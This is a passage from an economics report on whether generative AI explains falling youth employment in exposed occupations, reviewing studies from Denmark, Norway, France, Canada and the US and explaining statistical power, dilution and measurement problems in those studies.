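Young workers' employment has also fallen in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. If AI had caused the decline, it should have been steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in total hours or in the share of jobs held by young workers. Hiring and departures hadn't changed either.

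They could rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at these workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, the largest possible effect on the overall share is

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. AI adoption at workplaces that encourage it could therefore explain at most about a quarter of the decline, and the best estimate is that it explains almost none.

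This study is the best evidence against the idea that firms had already replaced young workers with chatbots by the end of 2024. Its main weakness is that workers at the comparison workplaces used chatbots too. Daily use was 18% where employers only encouraged it and 7% where they had no policy promoting it, a difference of 11 percentage points. If each daily user reduced the labor an employer needed by a tenth of a worker, hours at the encouraging workplaces would fall by only about 1% relative to the others, and the study can't rule out an effect that small.

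The comparison also can't detect a loss that both groups share, for example if all employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". They argue it is small because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed steady at 20%. That is good evidence against a large overall loss, but a hiring freeze limited to beginners would barely change that share.

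The results for small firms are less settled. An average across workplaces of all sizes could hide the slower growth that Denmark's central bank found among small early adopters. The survey also asked about chatbots when few workers had AI agents that could finish a long task alone, and it can't show what happened to Danish jobs in 2025 or 2026.

### Norway, France and Canada

More recent studies from other countries also find weaker youth hiring without a clear link to AI. Facius and Iacono (*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, 2026) found small, statistically insignificant declines for young workers in exposed jobs in Norway. When they repeated the analysis as if AI had arrived earlier, the effect was larger for most age groups, which suggests that at least part of the decline continued an older trend.

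Their data begin in 2015 and cover a longer period than most studies of such trends. Iacono still told AlphaGalileo, in *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, that it may become even harder for young people to enter exposed occupations, but that it is too early to tell.

In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer permanent contracts are ending too, so the total number of jobs has not clearly fallen. Employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from employment at other firms. The Danish result was similar, but it came from a time when AI use was less widespread. A separate Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026.

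When fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, which can reduce hiring. Young people then have more trouble finding work even if AI has replaced nobody. Rules that protect long-serving staff can also concentrate job losses among recent hires, a possibility that Meng and Chen note in Swedish research.

Statistics Canada reached a similar conclusion in a study described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Young Canadians are finding it harder to get a job, but hiring has also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI. This points to a weak job market, though it doesn't rule out a smaller additional effect of AI in the exposed occupations.

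An American study found that local industries more exposed to AI had gained output and jobs. In Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, the study's coauthor describes how the researchers compared the same industry in different states. For example, the oil and gas business in Texas is more exposed than the one in Oklahoma because it employs more programmers and marketers. The result is consistent with Tucker, because an industry can grow while hiring fewer people in their early twenties.

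### What tax records add

If Larkfield moved ten agents onto freelance contracts, the QWI would show ten separations, because the self-employed don't pay into unemployment insurance. Tax records would show the same ten people receiving contractor payments from Larkfield, along with any wages they earned elsewhere. A researcher could then tell a lost job from a change of contract and check whether the agents' total income had fallen.

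Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, used American tax records to count people who work through online platforms, such as drivers and couriers. The main evidence is Form 1099, which a business files with the IRS when it pays a contractor. The number of platform workers receiving these forms tripled between 2019 and 2023, to about 5.6 million. Other contract work reported on the forms fell more than 11% below its pre-pandemic level.

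Neither that 11% decline nor the rise in platform work is good evidence about AI's effect on freelancers. The decline occurred across industries and mainly among people with low profits, and overall freelance work had already dropped in 2020. The rise in platform work came mostly in 2020 and 2021, when demand for deliveries soared.

Tax records can also show changes that never happened, because the numbers depend on who has to file which form. A business must report payments of $600 or more to a contractor, but some platforms use a different version of the form, which federal law required only above $20,000 and 200 transactions. Through 2016, most large platforms filed it for all their workers anyway. Some stopped in 2017, and nearly a million platform workers a year disappeared from the records. A driver who earned $8,000 in both 2016 and 2017 could have appeared in the data for 2016 but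 not for 2017.

Garin and colleagues estimated this gap through 2018 using data from Massachusetts and Vermont, which require platforms to report all payments of $600 or more. Platform work kept growing steadily in those two states while the national count was flat.

The pandemic caused a different error, because the IRS never finished processing the paper forms for 2019. Garin and colleagues estimate that the true number of contractors that year was about 1.3 times the recorded number. If the same 130 people did contract work in 2019 and 2020, the records would show 100 in 2019 and 130 in 2020, a false increase of 30%. Platforms file electronically, so this error mainly affects smaller businesses and the freelancers they hire.

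The number of people who reported self-employment income on their tax returns and had a matching Form 1099 stayed constant from 2019 to 2023, while the number without a form increased. Some of those without a form may have been new freelancers with private clients. Others may have done the same work as before and started reporting it. There is no business filing to check their figures against.

Garin and colleagues still consider the tax forms the best available measure of gig work over time. Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded, and bank records can miss drivers whose platform pays them on its own debit card. But the delay in the data seriously limits research on AI. Their paper appeared in June 2026 with data that end in 2023, so it covers only the first year after ChatGPT's release.

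## How large a loss of jobs the data could detect

Several of the studies above found no clear effect of AI on employment. Such a result rules out only effects above a certain size, which is smaller when the estimate is more precise. Most of these studies could easily have missed a loss of several percent of the jobs in exposed occupations.

### What "no effect" rules out

An estimate's standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero. Every value inside the interval is compatible with the data.

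For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 2.2-percentage-point shortfall among young workers in the American Community Survey, with an interval of −5.5 to +1.1 points. That interval includes both no effect and a 5-point loss, but excludes the 13.2-point gap in ADP's data for the same years.

Economists also calculate how large a true effect must be for a study to have a good chance of finding it. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level:

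smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance. The 0.84 is a safety margin, because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time.

The main payroll comparison of exposed and unexposed young workers has a standard error of 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, so its smallest detectable effect is about 10 points. Smaller losses would usually go unnoticed:

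| True loss | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% |
| 5 points | 28% |
| 10 points | 79% |
| 15 points | 99% |

Low power also exaggerates the results that reach significance. With this standard error, an estimate must be at least 7.1 points to be significant. If the true loss were 5 points, every significant estimate would overstate it by at least 40%.

The 17.9-point payroll gap is far above the smallest effect the data could detect. But with all three adjustments, including the one for education, that minimum rises to 16 points. The remaining 8-point gap is below it, so the gap's lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

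### Dilution

Comparing occupations instead of firms dilutes AI's effect, and the dilution is worse if some firms in unexposed occupations use AI too. Suppose 50% of employers in exposed occupations use AI, compared with 20% in unexposed ones, and adopters cut 5% of their jobs. Exposed occupations lose 2.5% of their jobs and unexposed ones lose 1%. The visible gap is

0.30 × 5% = 1.5%

With the payroll study's standard error, researchers would have about a 6% chance of detecting that 1.5-point gap. Adopters would have to cut a third of their jobs to produce a 10-point gap. Detecting the 1.5-point gap reliably would take about 45 times as many independent observations. Adding workers to the sample wouldn't achieve this, because the comparison relies on several hundred occupations that grow at different rates for many reasons.

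*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) corrects for the dilution by dividing the difference in outcomes between two exposure groups by the difference in their adoption rates, so 1.5% ÷ 0.30 recovers the 5%. The paper studies productivity, but the arithmetic is the same for jobs. Dividing also magnifies errors. A chance error of 1 percentage point in the outcome difference becomes 3.3 points if adoption rates differ by 30 points, and 33 points if they differ by only 3. The method also assumes that exposure affects the outcome only through AI use.

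Differences in adoption may be small, because exposure alone predicts poorly who uses AI. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that exposure explains 14% of the variation in adoption across occupations. Their index, which also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI for each task, explains almost 60%. Sorting occupations by such an index should reduce the dilution. However, they infer those costs partly from adoption itself, which improves the index's fit.

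Employers may respond to AI by changing the tasks within jobs, which a count of workers by occupation would miss. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to rate the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings. From the third quarter of 2023, the average exposure of advertised work to AI fell. About 52% of the fall came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs.

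### If every hour saved became a lost job

In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) compare several of these results with a benchmark they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the time workers save with AI into job cuts.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1–6.3% of their work hours and saving 1.4–2.2% of their hours. For the dates in the main comparison, an hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours. If all the time saved were converted into job cuts, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its work time would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. Nationally, a saving of 2.2% of work hours would equal about 3.5 million jobs.

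To turn this into a prediction for each occupation, Meng and Chen assume that AI hours rise in proportion to Anthropic's observed exposure score:

change in log employment = −q × D × u

Here u is the occupation's observed exposure, D converts exposure into a share of work time, and q is the employment loss per unit of AI time. In the main comparison D is 0.46, so an occupation with an exposure of 0.5 would use AI for 23% of its work time. Full conversion corresponds to a q of 0.36, at which that occupation would lose about 8% of its jobs.

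The main comparison repeats an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, using the Current Population Survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in more exposed occupations grew by about 1.3% relative to less exposed ones, with a 95% interval from −5.0% to +7.6%. Full conversion, a q of 0.36, would have produced a relative loss of about 4.6%. The lower end of the interval, a loss of 5.0%, corresponds to a q of 0.39, so the study can't rule out full conversion.

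The interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a smallest detectable effect of about 9 points. If employers had cut jobs to match every hour saved, this study would have had about a 30% chance of finding a significant decline.

Other comparisons also cannot rule out full conversion. One, based on work by Bharat Chandar, a coauthor of the payroll study, is consistent with a q as high as 0.45, while the benchmark for the dates it covers is 0.35. Another uses official employment estimates for 686 occupations, and its standard error would have to be 51–64% smaller to rule out full conversion.

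The Budget Lab comparison comes so close to excluding full conversion that the details of the calculation matter. When Meng and Chen removed an earlier trend and simulated 499 samples, the result appeared to exclude full conversion, but it no longer did when they simulated almost two million.

The assumption about AI hours matters more. Across 22 broad occupation groups, hours of AI use rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as the assumption requires, although that estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of individual occupations, full conversion would produce a gap of about 1 point, far too small for any of these comparisons to rule out.

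Meng and Chen also assume that AI has the same effect per hour in every occupation and that nothing else changed employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs. They chose some details, such as which occupations to include, after seeing the results. Job losses could exceed full conversion, because employers who expect AI to improve could cut more jobs than its current time savings would account for.

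These comparisons will become more informative if AI use grows. If AI hours doubled and the standard error stayed the same, full conversion would produce a gap of about 9 points, which the study could probably detect.

The Danish workplace study is already more informative about young workers. Chatbot use was about 35 percentage points higher where employers encouraged it than where they took no initiative, and users saved about 3% of their time, so encouragement saved about 1% of all work hours. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out losses of young workers' jobs larger than about 0.36% of staff at those workplaces. Meng and Chen calculate that the loss of young workers' jobs was therefore equivalent to at most about a third of the extra time saved. This assumes that employees who used chatbots because of the encouragement saved as much time as other users, and that older workers' employment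 did not change.

### What unemployment figures can miss

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic estimate that their comparison of unemployment rates could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the most exposed group relative to the unexposed group. They call this a "ballpark estimate".

They illustrate it with much larger shocks. Unemployment doubled in the Great Recession, and a similar shock to exposed workers would raise their rate from 3% to 6%. If employers laid off every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the most exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally. Meng and Chen make the comparison more precisely and estimate a rise of 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.58.

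But a small rise in unemployment can hide a lot of displacement, because people who lose their jobs don't all become unemployed or stay unemployed for long. In Meng and Chen's model, a quarter of those who lose a job to AI become unemployed, and each month 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking. If AI eliminated 1.8% of exposed jobs every month, unemployment would level off only one point higher:

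0.25 × 1.8% ÷ 0.45 = 1%

At that rate, AI would eliminate more than a fifth of exposed jobs in a year. The model probably overestimates how much job loss could go undetected, since losses on that scale would make new jobs harder to find and keep people unemployed for longer.

Unemployment figures are especially poor at showing a loss of entry-level jobs. In the Dallas Fed study *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people entered those jobs directly from outside the workforce. A student who stays in school because there are no openings doesn't count as unemployed.

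Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The rate for exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. The result is barely statistically significant, so the estimate may well be too large.

### Comparing occupations and comparing firms

Researchers who compare exposed and unexposed occupations risk mistaking the effects of other shocks for those of AI. Meng and Chen's analysis of 686 occupations found no significant link between exposure and employment growth when it compared occupations only within the same broad group. Across all occupations, it found a statistically significant fall in employment of about 2.7% for each standard deviation of exposure, but the same comparison for 2016–19, before ChatGPT, also showed a fall of 1.6%.

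Comparing AI-adopting firms with non-adopting firms avoids much of this problem, because both groups may employ the same kinds of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with this approach, citing work by Chandar and Klein Teeselink.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so job changes at firms that adopt it may have other causes. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, and Ramp's heavy spenders were probably growing. A struggling company may buy it as part of a plan to cut costs. The GitHub Copilot study reduced this problem by using the timing of contract reviews.

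Adoption is also hard to measure. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, while senior employment changed little. This appears to contradict the Danish result, but they identified adopters from job postings that asked for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this method captures the use of general tools such as chatbots. A company that advertises for AI specialists may be reorganizing much more deeply than one that buys chatbot subscriptions.

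Random errors in measuring adoption tend to make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose AI causes firms that use it to cut 5% of their jobs. If a fifth of the firms recorded as adopters don't use AI and a fifth of those recorded as non-adopters do, AI causes average cuts of 4% in the first group and 1% in the second. The measured effect is then 3 percentage points instead of 5.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also hide jobs lost in anticipation of AI. If Larkfield's competitors stop hiring because they plan to buy an AI tool next year, their staff shrinks while they still count as non-adopters. A comparison of occupations would include that loss.

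Finally, a firm's use of AI can affect its competitors. Suppose an adopter and a rival have 1,000 employees each. The adopter wins some of the rival's customers and grows to 1,050, while the rival shrinks to 930. If we compare the two, adoption appears to raise employment growth by 12 percentage points (5% + 7%), even though the firms together employ 20 fewer people.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other groups. Those workers have also changed activities within their jobs more often. Because the adoption data don't come from the workers themselves, the study can't show that those who used AI were the ones affected.

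*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* uses measures of AI exposure that vary by firm as well as by occupation. Using data from 2010 to 2023, it finds that higher average exposure reduces a firm's demand for an occupation, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks offsets some of the loss by letting workers move to other tasks. Demand could therefore change differently for two occupations with the same average exposure.

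### How the conflicting findings fit together

Payroll records show a decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, Danish records show no difference linked to employers' chatbot policies, and heavy AI spenders are growing. All three results could come from the same economy. The invented economy below has 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations. A general slowdown reduces their employment by 12% at ordinary firms, AI removes another 1% at ordinary adopters, and a few heavy spenders grow because of new funding.

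| Employers | Young workers before | Change | Young workers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters | 600 | −12% | 528 |
| Ordinary adopters | 380 | −13% | 331 |
| Heavy AI spenders | 20 | +10% | 22 |
| All | 1,000 | −12% | 881 |

Payroll records would show the 12% decline, but AI caused only about 4 of the 119 job losses. A comparison of ordinary adopters with non-adopters would probably miss the one-point difference, and a study of heavy spenders would find growth.

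The same numbers would fit an economy in which AI caused almost all the losses, if non-adopters had stopped hiring because they expected to automate or had lost customers to firms that used AI. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence.

The timing of the early decline is evidence against AI as its main cause. The payroll gap between the most and least exposed young workers averaged 13.2 points in 2024, about two-thirds of the 20.5 points it reached by mid-2026, so most of the gap opened during the period the Danish study covers. Meng and Chen also found relative declines of similar size in the 2001 and 2008–09 downturns. Executives' survey answers are also evidence against a widespread hiring freeze in anticipation of AI.

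AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since 2024, because more firms now use it and it can do longer tasks. The GitHub Copilot study is good evidence that AI can reduce hiring. The link between payroll declines and automated Claude use is weaker evidence for this explanation.

New funding probably explains the heavy spenders' growth better than AI does, and that growth doesn't contradict a decline in employment among young workers at larger firms. The evidence points mainly to a general hiring slowdown that hit young workers in exposed jobs hardest. AI seems to have contributed less, though its contribution has probably grown since 2024.

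### The missing dataset

To measure displacement more directly, researchers need records of AI use and employment for the same workers over several years. The records would have to include people who don't use AI and continue after anyone leaves a job. They would also have to list each worker's occupation, since the same tool may replace some workers and assist others.

Detecting a small effect on employment would not take an enormous dataset. Suppose 10% of workers leave employment in a year and AI use raises that to 11%. A study would need about 15,000 AI users and 15,000 non-users to detect the difference with 80% power, if their outcomes were independent. Coworkers often lose their jobs together, so a real study would need more people.

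The Danish project comes closest, but it measured AI use in only two surveys, and its published employment results end in 2024. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether those who began using AI agents in 2025 or 2026 later worked less than those who didn't.

Nobody has published an equivalent for the United States. Anthropic has linked survey answers to Claude use, but not to later employment records. Economists have begun linking businesses' answers about AI to their employees' W-2 tax forms. The linked data can show whether a worker's employer used AI, but not whether the worker did. In March 2026 the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, announced a grant for *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project using new data on firms' adoption of AI.

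People who choose to use AI may differ from others in ways no record captures, so even a complete dataset would not show how workers' careers would have gone without it. The strongest test would be to give AI tools first to randomly chosen teams at large employers, then track everyone's employment, including that of people who leave. This would still miss jobs lost at competitors, so researchers would also need to track employment across the whole industry.
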